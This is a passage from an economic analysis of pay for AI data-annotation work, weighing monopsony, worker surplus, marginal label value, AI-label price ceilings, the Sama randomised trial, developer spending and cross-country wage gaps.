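The surplus of workers is a problem for the monopsony argument. If dozens of people are waiting for every job at $1.30 an hour, a vendor can hire as many as it likes without raising pay. The labor supply it faces at that wage is almost infinitely elastic, so by the formula workers should earn their full marginal revenue product. On this reasoning, low pay in a crowded market means that an extra hour of work is worth little.

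But a vendor with a long queue could also cut pay until the queue disappeared. Caldwell and colleagues consider one possible reason vendors don't, which is that workers put in less effort when they have little to lose. In their model, a worker is careful only if the wage exceeds the alternative by at least a premium, equal to the value of avoiding the effort divided by the chance that the employer catches and fires a careless worker. If avoiding the effort is worth 15 cents an hour to the worker and the employer catches one careless worker in four, the premium is 60 cents an hour.

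An employer that can tell which applicants have good alternatives will turn them away, even though they would accept the wage. In that case, with an elasticity of 2 and work worth $6 an hour, the 60-cent premium raises the wage from $4.00 to $4.20. This leaves a queue of willing applicants, and everyone who gets a job still earns 30 per cent less than they produce. If the employer cannot tell applicants apart, there can be a queue with no markdown, because the wage needed to get careful work equals the value of the last hour. A queue therefore doesn't show whether pay is below the work's value.

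Data work resembles the first of these situations in some respects. Vendors use qualification tests, trial levels and approval rates to choose among applicants, and some have recruited heavily in places where people badly need the income. Recruiting in a country in crisis has much the same effect as rejecting people with better options, though none of this shows that vendors reject them deliberately. There may also be far more people waiting for an entry-level account than people with a trusted account, the right language and a free evening when an American client posts tasks. A vendor could therefore have thousands of applicants and still have real power over the few hundred annotators it relies on.

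A shortage of tasks may help explain the very low elasticities on Mechanical Turk, since people who want more work than they can get will take a task at 3 cents as readily as at 5 cents. If so, some of the apparent buyers' power is a result of the surplus of workers.

A legal minimum wage would have different effects under the two explanations. In the example with a sole buyer, a minimum of $3.80 would raise hiring from 260 workers to 300, because the buyer could no longer save money by hiring fewer people at a lower rate. If buyers had only 100 jobs to offer, the same minimum would create no new jobs and leave 200 people waiting for work.

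## The case that the work is not underpriced

Economists who doubt that data work is underpriced base their argument mainly on how much one more hour of it adds to a buyer's revenue. Vendors and development agencies defend the pay by pointing out that the jobs are often better than the workers' other options.

### The last label and the average label

Suppose the first 1,000 labels raise a model's accuracy by 20 percentage points, the next 1,000 raise it by one, and each point is worth $1,000 to the buyer. The 2,000 labels are worth $21,000, or an average of $10.50 each. But a buyer who already has the first thousand will pay at most $1 a label for the second thousand. If the labels are interchangeable and sell at a single price, the first thousand also sell for at most $1 each. At that price, the workers get $2,000 and the buyer keeps the other $19,000 in value.

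Economists have long explained the low price of water in the same way. Nobody can live without water, but another litre is worth little to someone who has plenty. By this argument, dividing an AI company's revenue by the hours of labelling behind its product does not give the value of an hour of labelling, though people often reason about data work this way.

This argument does not show that pay couldn't be higher. The last label is worth only $1 because the buyer ordered 2,000, and the buyer ordered that many because they were cheap. At $5 a label, the buyer would stop after the first thousand, and the workers would earn $5,000 instead of $2,000 for half the work. If one labeller refused to work for $1 a label, the buyer would lose almost nothing, but if everyone refused, the buyer would lose the whole $21,000. Marginal value therefore limits what workers can get individually, but a union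 could in principle bargain for much more, though some jobs would be lost.

The argument is weaker if buyers have monopsony power, because the last label is then worth more than they pay for it. Returns may also stop falling if developers keep finding new things to label. *No Last Mile* (2026), a theoretical model of the market for human data, predicts lasting demand for this work because AI systems need it to stay reliable. In the model, pay is highest for tasks that need good judgement, since few people can do them and each extra hour is valuable. Low pay for routine labelling is consistent with this. But the model leaves out the market power of platforms, so it doesn't establish whether routine workers receive the full value of their last hour.

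### Data that many companies can reuse

A labeller can work for only one client at a time, but any number of companies can use the resulting labels. In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, Jones and Tonetti (2020) call this property nonrivalry. Their standard example is data that trains a machine learning algorithm.

Reusing labelled data can reduce the amount of work on offer. If five carmakers each commission labels for the same street images, labellers do the job five times, but they would do it only once if the carmakers shared one set. Sharing can also create work, because a dataset that costs $1,000 to make and is worth $400 to each carmaker will only exist if at least three of them share the cost.

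Jones and Tonetti expect companies to hoard data instead, for fear that a competitor will use it to displace them. That wastes data that others could have used, but it may give labellers five contracts instead of one. Some data also loses value with use, which *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) calls contamination. Test questions, for example, are a much less useful measure of a model that has already trained on them, so somebody has to write new ones.

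Reuse makes an hour of labelling more valuable overall, because several companies benefit from it. The worker gets none of that extra value without a right to further payment, like a songwriter's royalties. *The Economics of AI Training Data* documents deals for training data between 2020 and 2025, some worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and reports that most of them paid the original creators nothing. Jones and Tonetti find that giving consumers ownership of their data can come close to the best outcome for society. Their result is about personal data rather than labels, but it shows that low pay for the people behind the data depends on who owns the data as well as on reuse.

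One person's data can also substitute for another's. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) shows how this drives down the price of personal data. In an example from VoxEU's *Can we have too much data*, a platform values what it can learn about each of two users at 1. The first user values their privacy at 0.5 and the second at 2. If neither user's data revealed anything about the other, the first would sell and the second would not.

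But suppose the two users are so alike that data about one reveals nearly everything about the other. Once the first user sells, the second has hardly any privacy left to protect and will sell for almost nothing. The second user's sale also exposes the first, so the first can't hold out for 0.5 either. The platform gets both users' data for close to zero, and the second user loses privacy worth 2 while the platform gains information worth 1.

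Acemoglu and colleagues treat the low price of data as a market failure. Each seller ignores the harm to everyone else, which lowers the price and leads people to share too much. Competition between platforms does not solve the problem and may make it worse. Under some conditions, closing the market would leave people better off.

This reasoning applies best to data generation that reveals private information, such as recordings of voices or videos of family life. Drawing a box around a cyclist in an image reveals nothing about the labeller's neighbours. For this kind of labelling, substitutability only means that many people can do the work, which is the surplus of workers already described and not a separate market failure.

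In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) give a reason to distrust the low price of data even without a privacy problem. They argue that the dominant buyers have benefited from the idea that data is free, and that competition, regulation or a "data labor movement" could counter their power. The argument applies only partly to paid annotators, because the paper is about users of online platforms, who are not paid.

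### What an AI label costs

No company has much reason to pay a person more for a label than it would pay for an equally good one from an AI model. This puts a ceiling on hourly pay:

ceiling on hourly pay = price of an AI label × labels a person makes per hour

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compares human and AI labels for training classifiers, small models that sort text into categories, to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. Six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 comments for $416 including fees, or 8.3 cents a comment. GPT-5.2 labelled nearly 26,000 for $28, or about 0.1 cents each. The classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels did considerably better than those trained on the crowdworkers' labels when tested on comments that several people had labelled.

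Because some comments went to several people, the crowdworkers made about 8,150 judgements in 26 paid hours, or 313 an hour. GPT-5.2 would produce 313 labels for 34 cents, so a buyer who thought its labels were as good as human ones would pay a person no more than 34 cents an hour. These crowdworkers earned £9 ($12) an hour. By this calculation, even the median Kenyan outsourcing employee, who earned $1.10 an hour in 2022, would be too expensive.

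Companies are already replacing labellers on this scale. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that TikTok uses to label videos that may break its rules. The system matched the quality of human labelling while cutting human work by 27 per cent for sexually suggestive videos, 52 per cent for clickbait and 85 per cent for misleading promotions. A model running on TikTok's own computers labelled a video for about 7 per cent of what a person cost. To compete on the videos the model handles well, people would have to charge less than a tenth of their current price.

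Elsewhere the ceiling on pay is much higher, because it depends on the price of the cheapest model that does the job well enough. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compares ways to label which features of a product or service a reviewer liked or disliked. Three crowdworkers together cost 41 pence per example, or about 18 US cents per judgement. A model on the researchers' own hardware would cost at most a quarter of a cent per judgement, but GPT-5.2 Pro would cost about 36 cents, twice as much as one person. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) reports prices from $0.00002 to $0.28 per label for the models it tested. At 28 cents per label, the ceiling for someone who makes 313 judgements an hour would be about $88 an hour, which would not hold down anyone's pay.

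*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) points out that the price a provider charges for a model is not what the model costs to run. Buyers care only about the price, but if providers are selling below cost, the ceiling could rise when they stop.

Cheap AI labels can't explain why pay was low in the first place. Indian workers on Mechanical Turk earned a median of $1.66 an hour in 2015, years before a model could have taken over most of their tasks. When OpenAI hired Sama in 2021, it needed people because no existing model could do the work well enough. Cheap AI labels better explain why pay for routine work might not rise in future, and why there may be fewer hours of it.

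AI labels still depend on human work. TikTok trained the first version of its labeller on between one million and five million human-labelled videos for each type of problem. A later version doesn't need a steady supply of new labels, but TikTok got its best results by combining the two. On sexually suggestive videos, the later version was 79 per cent accurate by itself and 82.4 per cent accurate with the earlier one's help. The people who labelled those millions of videos made something that later replaced part of their work, and a price per video doesn't reflect that. Hakimi and colleagues also needed 1,200 human-labelled comments to find out which classifier was better, and they conclude that people remain essential as evaluators.

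The ceiling also applies only where the model's labels are good enough. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) cites research in which small changes to the instructions changed a model's labels and models did badly on subjective tasks such as detecting sarcasm. Much of that research is from 2023 and 2024, so newer models may do better, but many systems leave the hard cases to people. *A Hybrid Framework for Song Lyric Annotation Based on Human-LLM Alignment* (2026) sends about 26 per cent of lines to human annotators and estimates that this cuts labour costs by 70 per cent. The remaining work is harder and probably worth more per hour, so a good annotator's pay could rise even as total spending on annotators falls.

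### Better than the alternatives

Even if pay is below the work's value, workers may be better off with the job than without it. Egyptian platform workers earn slightly more per hour than the national average, and in the 2017 ILO survey almost all African respondents wanted more of this work. But such comparisons can mislead, because the people who get data jobs may have done well anyway.

Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021), in *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*, avoided that problem by assigning people at random. They studied 1,115 low-income people aged 18 to 35 who had finished secondary school and applied to Sama's free ten-day course in digital work. A control group of 281 did not get a place on the course, 286 took it without any chance of a job at Sama, and 548 took it and could then apply for a job there, which required passing an interview. The last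 survey took place about two and a half years later.

| After 2.5 years | Control group | Course only | Course and job referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly earnings, shillings | 13,440 | +2,033 (not significant) | +4,973 |
| Unemployed | 30% | −1 point (not significant) | −10 points |
| Hours worked per week | 27.3 | +0.7 (not significant) | +6.0 |

The group with a job referral earned 37 per cent more than the control group, although only half of them ever worked at Sama. The gain was 60 per cent for women and 26 per cent for men. Much of the overall gain came from working 22 per cent more hours, and earnings per hour were only about 12 per cent higher.

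Some of it also came from the timing of the interviews. Atkin and colleagues carried out about a fifth of the final interviews after Kenya's first pandemic restrictions, when the control group's income fell sharply and Sama's staff could work from home. Excluding those interviews left the earnings gain similar but reduced the extra hours from 6.0 to 3.8 a week, which would put the rise in hourly earnings nearer 20 per cent.

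Atkin and colleagues also estimated how much getting a job at Sama, separately from taking the course, raised monthly earnings. After 16 months the increase was 8,446 shillings, or 72 per cent of what the control group earned. After two and a half years it was 4,932 shillings, but the margin of error was so wide that they could not rule out zero.

The course alone produced no clear gain. After 16 months, people who took it without a referral were, if anything, doing slightly worse than the control group, and Atkin and colleagues suspect that many were holding out for digital jobs. This fits a surplus of workers, since people who knew how to do the work still struggled to get it. Sama's client orders determined how many people it hired, so some of the referral group's gain may also have come from taking jobs that other young Kenyans would otherwise have had.

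Development organisations see the trial as evidence for this way of creating employment. J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials, presents the approach as a way to widen access to good jobs in its summary, *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya*. Sama says the findings prove that "business can be a force for social good". The jobs in the trial paid an average of $301 a month including benefits, about two and a half times the minimum wage. At 22 nine-hour shifts a month, that is $1.52 an hour.

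The trial did not measure how Sama and its clients divided the value of the work, because Atkin and colleagues compared workers with other young Kenyans and did not examine what the clients paid. In the earlier example, a worker with a reservation wage of $1 does an hour of labelling that is worth $6 to the buyer. At $1.50, the worker is 50 per cent better off than with the alternative but gets only 50 cents of the $5 gain. A trial that compared this worker with someone in the alternative job would correctly find a large benefit, even though the buyer kept 90 per cent of the gain. For any given wage, the measured benefit is larger where the local alternatives are worse.

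### How much of the gain workers keep

Stanton and Thomas, in *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?*, estimated how the gains are shared on a large freelancing platform where workers apply for jobs and propose an hourly rate. Using about 170,000 job postings from 2008 to 2010, they measured how much a higher bid reduced a worker's chance of being hired. To do this, they used changes in bids caused by exchange rates and the number of rival applicants, which were unrelated to the job itself. Assuming that workers set their bids to maximise their expected gain, Stanton and Thomas then estimated the lowest rate each worker would have accepted.

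Workers who got a job earned about $1.97 an hour more than the lowest wage they would have accepted, and buyers gained $2.27 an hour. Workers therefore kept 46 per cent of the combined gain, even though there were far more applicants than jobs. Buyers looked at only 18 applicants on average and did not see them as interchangeable, so a good candidate could ask for more than that minimum.

The 46 per cent leaves out the platform's fee of about $1.14 an hour at average bids. If the whole fee was profit, the workers' share was 37 per cent. Applying also takes time, and only 8 per cent of workers were ever hired. After Stanton and Thomas deducted the cost of all applications, successful or not, the workers' total gain fell from $4.5 million to about $2 million.

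Data workers on task platforms probably keep less than the freelancers Stanton and Thomas studied. The average bid in that study was $11.43 an hour, for work such as programming, writing and design, and the study did not cover small tasks like labelling. Labellers usually can't propose a rate, and Dube and colleagues found that workers on Mechanical Turk respond only weakly to pay, which gives buyers more power than they had in Stanton and Thomas's market. Specialists are in a better position. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) uses data from the vendor micro1 on more than 1,000 lawyers, physicians, engineers and finance professionals, who earned more per hour from AI training tasks than in their main jobs. Professionals who would have earned less had little reason to sign up, so the data can't show what a typical lawyer would make.

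### How vendors and AI companies defend their pay

Scale AI says it publishes clear pay bands and that its hourly rates are at least the local minimum wage wherever it operates, Rojas reports in *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*. That guarantees little where the minimum is very low, as in Venezuela, where it was once about $1 a month. It also matters whether the hourly rate accounts for unpaid time. Rojas reports that Scale's platform Remotasks pays about one cent for tasks that can take hours. Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, likens such wages to "modern slavery".

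Kenyan labellers say that Remotasks, Scale's labelling platform, cut off their accounts in March 2024 without paying them what it owed. Scale says it closed the accounts because the workers had broken its rules, and that it paid for all completed tasks.

Anthropic told Rojas that it requires its suppliers to pay data labellers at least $16 an hour. That is about 12 times what the lowest-paid labellers on OpenAI's project took home. If the rule covers routine work in countries like Kenya, at least one large buyer is willing to pay far more than it needs to in order to compete with other local jobs. But the workers on Anthropic's 2022 project were mostly American, and $16 is an ordinary wage for Americans.

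## How much human data is worth to AI developers

Developers do not publish what an hour of data work is worth to them, but researchers have estimated what the data would cost to reproduce, how much it improves a model and how much developers spend on it. Government statisticians are preparing to count data as part of national wealth.

### What it would cost to write the training text again

Before anyone rates a chatbot's answers, its language model has learned from trillions of words, mostly scraped from the web without payment. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimated what it would cost to pay people to write that text from scratch.

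If people write 30 words a minute and earn $3.85 an hour, the median of the minimum wages in 167 countries, a trillion words take about 556 million hours to write and cost $2.14 billion.

Both assumptions are deliberately low. Thirty words a minute is a slow typing speed, but it leaves no time to think. At that rate, Kandpal and Raffel's own paper would have taken about two hours to write. By the same method, the 40 million words of the Encyclopaedia Britannica would cost $85,560 to write. The 15th edition actually cost $32 million before printing, almost 400 times as much.

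Kandpal and Raffel then compared the cost of the text with the cost of the training run (hardware, energy and in some cases staff) for 64 models released between 2016 and 2024. They report that the text cost 10 to 1,000 times as much. The ratio was 300 for GPT-4 but 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, well above the range they report. DeepSeek-V3 was famously cheap to train, and the ratio rises whenever a company trains more efficiently, even if the writers' contribution stays the same.

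The gap is much smaller when the comparison covers everything a company spends on developing models. OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development in 2025, according to *OpenAI财务数据* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's audited accounts. By Kandpal and Raffel's method, that would pay for about nine trillion words. A company can also train many models on the same text, so charging the text's full cost to each model counts that cost more than once.

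The calculation has a more basic problem as a guide to whether annotators are underpaid, because it measures the cost of the text and not its benefit to developers. For three of the ten companies examined, the text would have cost more than a year's revenue. A company facing that bill would buy fewer words and choose them more carefully. Kandpal and Raffel cite research in which training on the same text four times did little harm to model quality, so a developer might manage with a quarter of the words.

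The result also depends heavily on the wage, as the cost of the same trillion words shows:

| Pay assumed | Cost of a trillion words |
|---|---|
| $1.10 an hour (median at Kenyan outsourcing firms, 2022) | $0.6 billion |
| $3.85 an hour (Kandpal and Raffel) | $2.1 billion |
| $16 an hour (Anthropic's minimum for its suppliers) | $8.9 billion |
| $85 an hour (average for Mercor's specialists) | $47 billion |
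| 80 cents a word (what the Britannica cost) | $800 billion |

The text in every row is equally useful to a developer, but low pay makes it look less valuable, which misleads anyone checking for underpayment.

Replacement cost is a nearly circular way to value annotation. At the same rates, having a vendor remake the labels Sama made for OpenAI would cost the roughly $150,000 that OpenAI paid, so the method can't show whether they were worth $150,000 or $15 million. The calculation does show that people put an enormous amount of work into training text, nearly all of it before anybody thought of using it for AI.

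### What more human data does to a model

A better way to measure the benefit of human data is to give a model more or better data and see how much it improves. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) did this for reward models, the models that predict which of two answers people will prefer. It found that adding 12 million unchecked pairs of answers hardly improved the reward model. A model trained on 290,000 carefully selected pairs beat the best earlier open reward model, which was almost nine times its size.

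People fully checked fewer than 500,000 pairs, and software sorted tens of millions more. Each annotated pair cost 10 to 70 cents, so the human checking cost at most $350,000. The team credits this work with most of the improvement, although the pairs people checked made up only a couple of per cent of the final data. But the largest gains came at the automatic stage, so people deserve the credit only to the extent that the software was building on their judgements.

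Each pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes. If the quickest cost 10 cents and the slowest 70, the work cost $8.40 to $36 an hour, though that may include more than wages. The team also reports producing 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week. At that pace, half a million would take over three years, so either the figure is for one annotator or people checked far fewer pairs than the upper limit.

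Unchecked pairs added almost nothing, so an hour of careless annotation may be worth close to zero while an hour of careful checking is worth a good deal.

Even good data adds less as it accumulates. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) measured how a chatbot improves as its reward model learns from more comparisons. The improvement grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons and K is a limit on how far training may move the chatbot from its starting behaviour. Once log M exceeds K, more comparisons add nothing. Below that point they help, but less and less:

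| Comparisons | Improvement (1,000 comparisons = 1) | Contribution of the average comparison ÷ contribution of the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 1.15 | 18 |
| 100,000 | 1.29 | 23 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.41 | 28 |

A thousand times as many comparisons therefore produce only 41 per cent more improvement in the chatbot. The last column, calculated from the formula, shows the difference between average and marginal value. Suppose a developer buys a million comparisons at 40 cents each and stops because the next one would be worth less than that. If its revenue rises in proportion to the improvement, the average comparison is worth about $11. The developer pays $400,000 for data worth about $11 million, although the last annotator gets no less than the last comparison is worth.

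The formula fitted the experiments very closely, but a large AI model supplied the preferences instead of people, and the reward models were small. People disagree with each other and make mistakes in ways that a model may not. Revenue also may not rise in proportion to quality. If a slight lead over a rival wins many customers, the last comparison could be worth much more than 40 cents.

The formula also describes only more data of the same kind. A developer that wants its model to handle both poetry and tax returns needs comparisons about tax returns, and the first thousand of those may still help a lot. This would explain why developers keep buying human data even though the value of additional data of one kind falls steeply. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news site 虎嗅, reports that developers are moving from simple labels to whole tasks, simulated workplaces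 and programs that check whether a model has succeeded.

The same article reports that Chinese AI labs have begun to calculate the return on the data they buy. They run ablations, training a model with and without a batch of data and comparing the results, and they blacklist suppliers whose data proves to be poor. An ablation comes closer than any other test to measuring what one more batch is worth, but a lab that published its results would show suppliers how much they could charge and rivals what to buy.

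Poor human data can also mislead a developer about its own progress. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test of programming ability whose problems people had already screened. Of 138 problems checked, 82 (59.4 per cent) had substantial faults. If an engineer had caught those faults earlier, developers might have avoided choosing the wrong version of a model. That could be worth far more than a few hours of an engineer's pay, but nobody seems to have estimated how much.

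### What developers spend

Developers' accounts do not list human data separately, so outsiders have to piece the figure together.

| | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, all spending | $34 billion | 2025 |
| OpenAI, research and development | $19.2 billion | 2025 |
| Anthropic, computing and infrastructure | nearly $10 billion | July–September 2026 |
| Mercor, sales to developers of AI models | about $560 million | January–June 2026 |

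Zitron, who saw the audited accounts, reports the OpenAI total in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026). OpenAI paid $10.6 billion of its research budget to Microsoft, which supplies it with computing power. The remaining $8.6 billion had to cover staff, other suppliers and data, so OpenAI must have spent less than that on human data if it counts it as research.

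Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, puts computing at 58 per cent of the company's revenue for the quarter, which includes the cost of running models for customers as well as training them.

Mercor sold about $280 million of data and evaluation a quarter across all its AI developer clients, around 3 per cent of what Anthropic alone spent on computing. Mercor is growing fast, and its June sales were equivalent to $2 billion a year, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). Scale AI, Surge AI and other vendors also sell human data, and some developers hire people directly. Even if the industry's total were five times Mercor's sales, it would be about 14 per cent of Anthropic's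 computing bill.

According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*, OpenAI expected to spend $500 million in one year on acquiring training data, falling to $200 million a year by the end of the decade. The forecast probably dates from 2024, when, by Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI spent $3 billion on computing power for training and $1 billion on research computing. If so, it would have spent one dollar on data for every eight on this computing. Some of the data money would have gone to publishers for their archives, so the share for data workers was smaller.

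The forecast decline looks doubtful now that AI developers have spent more than $500 million in six months at Mercor alone, but computing costs are rising even faster. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reports that OpenAI expects training to cost nearly $440 billion by the end of the decade.

Advocates of higher pay are right that developers could afford it, but that doesn't show how much the work is worth. OpenAI's $150,000 contract with Sama bought about 12,000 hours of work at $12.50 an hour. Raising junior labellers' take-home pay from $1.40 to $16 an hour for all those hours would have cost about $175,000 extra, or 0.0005 per cent of OpenAI's 2025 spending.

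Human data can be valuable even if it takes up a small share of a developer's budget. A developer that spends sensibly will move money between computing and data until the last dollar spent on each improves its models equally. If the developer has monopsony power as a buyer of data, the last dollar it spends on data is worth more than the last dollar it spends on computing.

This comparison works for dollars spent on data but not for hours of labelling, because a vendor's hourly price does not show how much of the hour's value the labeller produced. It also assumes that developers know how much they gain from data, and the Chinese labs' recent interest in measuring returns suggests that some developers did not.

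Investors' valuations are no better as a measure. Investors valued Mercor at $20 billion when it raised $750 million in November 2026. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), by Mercor's chief executive, argues that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models improve. Foody has an obvious interest in this being true, although Mercor's sales so far support him. But the $20 billion is a price for Mercor's future profits, which depend partly on how little it pays contractors. Mercor expects the share of revenue left after direct costs to rise from 33 to 56 per cent by 2030, which could happen because it sells more software or because contractors get a smaller share.

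### How national accounts value data

Countries calculate GDP using an international set of rules called the System of National Accounts. Under the 2008 version, data that a company makes for its own use is not an asset, and the cost of producing it is an ordinary expense. The 2025 version treats it as an investment, like a machine or software. The UN Statistical Commission endorsed the change in 2024, according to a draft handbook from the UN Statistics Division, and countries are due to adopt it in 2029 or 2030. A UN Statistics Division background paper describes the change as one of the few revisions expected to affect GDP.

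Companies rarely sell the data they make for themselves, so statisticians have no market price to use. They add up the costs of production instead. Santiago Calderón (2026), in *Toward Economics Statistics On*, explains how the US Bureau of Economic Analysis plans to do this:

value of data made in a year = F × the sum, over all occupations, of (workers × average pay × share of time spent making data)

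The factor F scales labour costs up to cover equipment, supplies and other expenses. The bureau calculates it by dividing the total output of two computing industries by their labour costs. It estimates how much of their time workers spend making data, mostly using the skills listed in job advertisements. The estimate is 90 per cent for data entry keyers and 40 per cent for data scientists.

Suppose a company has ten data entry keyers earning $40,000 each, and F is 2. Their data would be valued at 2 × 10 × $40,000 × 0.9, or $720,000. If the company paid them half as much for the same work, the value in official statistics would fall to $360,000, even though the data would be just as useful. The method wasn't designed to detect a gap between workers' pay and the value of what they make, and it can't, because it assumes that total costs equal the value of output.

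A total based on wages includes almost no unpaid work. People who label traffic lights in captchas earn no wage, so the total counts only the time of the employees who collect and organise their answers.

By the bureau's experimental estimate, American investment in such data rose from $205 billion in 1997 to $875 billion in 2024. The stock of data was worth $1,966 billion in 2024, assuming it loses a third of its value each year. These figures cover the work of accountants, clerks and many other people in every industry, so they don't measure what AI training data is worth. Data made for research and development belongs to a separate category, which would probably include much of the material for training AI models.

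The American figure also would not directly include labelling done in Nairobi, because it starts from the American payroll. Data bought from a foreign vendor would normally be recorded at the price the company paid. Both methods value data by its cost, so a country whose people label data for $1.40 an hour will seem to produce very little of value. A government that used these statistics to decide whether its data industry deserved support, or a better price from foreign clients, could easily underrate the industry.

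### Which work is worth more than its pay

The gap between value and pay is clearest for people who are not paid at all. 虎嗅 reports that Chinese AI developers pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a single step-by-step record of how somebody used an app. A full recording of a task at work can sell for around 10,000 yuan ($1,500). A contact at DeepSeek advised one founder with a profitable app to give up on the product and sell data instead.

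虎嗅 got these prices from industry insiders, and these may be asking prices that few buyers pay. But if a lab buys 10,000 such records at 1,000 yuan or more each, every record, including the last, must be worth at least that much to it. The app's owner sells the records, while the users whose actions they record normally get only the use of the product. Even if recording and cleaning the data accounted for most of the price, the users' contribution would be worth far more than nothing.

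The evidence on the value of web text is weaker. Kandpal and Raffel point out that AI companies have signed licensing deals with Reddit, Reuters and other owners of large collections. These deals show that developers will pay for text when its owner can withhold it or sue, but part of the payment may be for avoiding a lawsuit. One person's blog posts would add almost nothing to a model trained on trillions of words.

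Kandpal and Raffel also discuss an objection to paying writers. A software engineer who learns a technique from a blog post and wins a promotion owes the blogger nothing, so perhaps an AI company doesn't either. This objection is about what writers are owed and doesn't affect the value of their text, since the post was plainly useful to the engineer.

Specialists' pay shows that some human data is worth a lot to AI developers. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney. A developer would not keep paying that rate for work it thought was worth much less, but we don't know whether it values the work at slightly more than $400 an hour or many times more.

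For workers who earn one or two dollars an hour, the best evidence of what their work is worth to developers is still the price that clients pay vendors, such as OpenAI's $12.50 an hour, which also covers the vendor's other costs. There seems to be no published estimate of how much revenue a developer gains from one more hour of routine labelling, transcription or moderation. To produce one, a developer would have to train a model with and without the labels, work out how many customers the difference won or lost, and divide the result by the hours worked. Chinese labs already train models both ways, but the effect on customers would be much harder to measure, because people also choose a chatbot for its price, its speed or because their employer bought it.

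## Why similar work pays differently across countries and specialisms

Differences in pay are an indirect test of the explanations for low pay. If pay depended only on what the work produces, two people who did the same task equally well would earn the same wherever they lived. If they don't, something else must also affect their pay, such as the other jobs open to them.

### Freelancers in different countries

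The best data on these pay differences cover freelancing in general. For *The International Price of Remote Work*, Brinatti, Cavallo and colleagues (2023) collected the profiles of 100,023 workers in 183 countries who had earned money on a large website for remote jobs. Three-quarters did web development, design, sales, writing or administration, and the occupation closest to annotation is probably data entry. Over half of the clients were American, and in 87 per cent of jobs the client and the worker lived in different countries.

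The team compared the pay for each job with the worker's country, the client's country, and the worker's occupation, experience, test scores and ratings. The worker's country accounted for 31 per cent of the variation in pay, more than all the other factors combined. The client's country accounted for 0.04 per cent. On average, Indian workers earned a third of what American workers did.

Pay also rose with income per head in the worker's country, with an elasticity of 0.22. By that estimate, a worker in a country with a tenth of America's income per head would earn about 40 per cent less than an American with the same record, for example $6 an hour instead of $10. Local wages in two such countries would differ far more, so remote work narrows the pay gap but doesn't close it.

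Clients who pay well may tend to hire in rich countries, which could explain part of the difference. When Brinatti and colleagues compared people working for the same client, the elasticity fell to 0.15, so the gap shrank but remained. Workers in richer countries might also be better in ways that tests and ratings miss, which is harder to rule out. To check this, the team looked at 88,399 changes in pay between one job and the same worker's next, from 2012 to 2020. When a currency falls against the dollar, local jobs pay less in dollars, but workers' skills stay the same. If pay reflected skill alone, their dollar rates should not change.

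A 10 per cent fall in the currency lowered the worker's dollar rate by about 2 per cent. A freelancer who charged $10 and whose currency lost half its value would end up charging about $8.70, which is still worth 74 per cent more in local money than before. This elasticity of 0.20 is close to the 0.22 found by comparing countries, which suggests that the link between rates and national income comes mostly from local conditions and very little from hidden differences in skill. This assumes that exchange rates don't move together with workers' productivity, which is reasonable over a few months. The rates on workers' profiles moved less than half as much, partly because many people left them unchanged.

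Clients could in principle hire in the cheapest country until rates were equal everywhere. In Brinatti and colleagues' model they stop short of that because they see workers from different countries as imperfect substitutes. Remote pay then follows local pay with an elasticity of

s ÷ (s + c)

where s measures how readily people in a country move into remote work when it pays more, and c measures how readily clients replace workers from one country with workers from another. A value of 0.2 means that c is four times s. If clients saw no difference between countries, c would be infinite and local pay would not matter at all. Nobody in this model has monopsony power, so a pay gap between countries doesn't by itself show that buyers are holding wages down.

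Freelancers also respond to each other's rates. When competitors' rates changed by 10 per cent, a worker's own rate changed by about 7.4 per cent, while rate changes in the least similar line of work had no clear effect. This supports the surplus explanation. A crisis that makes one country's workers cheaper also lowers pay for people doing the same work elsewhere, by an amount that depends on that country's share of the jobs.

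### One project, five countries

Freelancers on that website set their own rates, but on data work platforms the buyer usually sets the rate, sometimes a different one for each country. Appen's task platform, CrowdGen, recruited people in at least five countries for a single project. The Philippine advert, CrowdGen's *Project Coffee*, is for fluent English speakers to tag images and film 90-second reactions to pictures, for up to 20 hours a week. The adverts for other countries describe much the same work.

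| Advert | Hourly rate |
|---|---|
| CrowdGen, Philippines | $7 |
| CrowdGen, Brazil | $7 |
| CrowdGen, Colombia | $2 |
| CrowdGen, Egypt | $2 |
| CrowdGen, India | $2 |

The Brazilian figure may be a mistake. That advert mentions that pay may vary by location within the United States, so CrowdGen probably copied at least some of its text from an American version. CrowdGen may also have posted the adverts months apart. A second Indian advert for what appears to be the same job offers $4.

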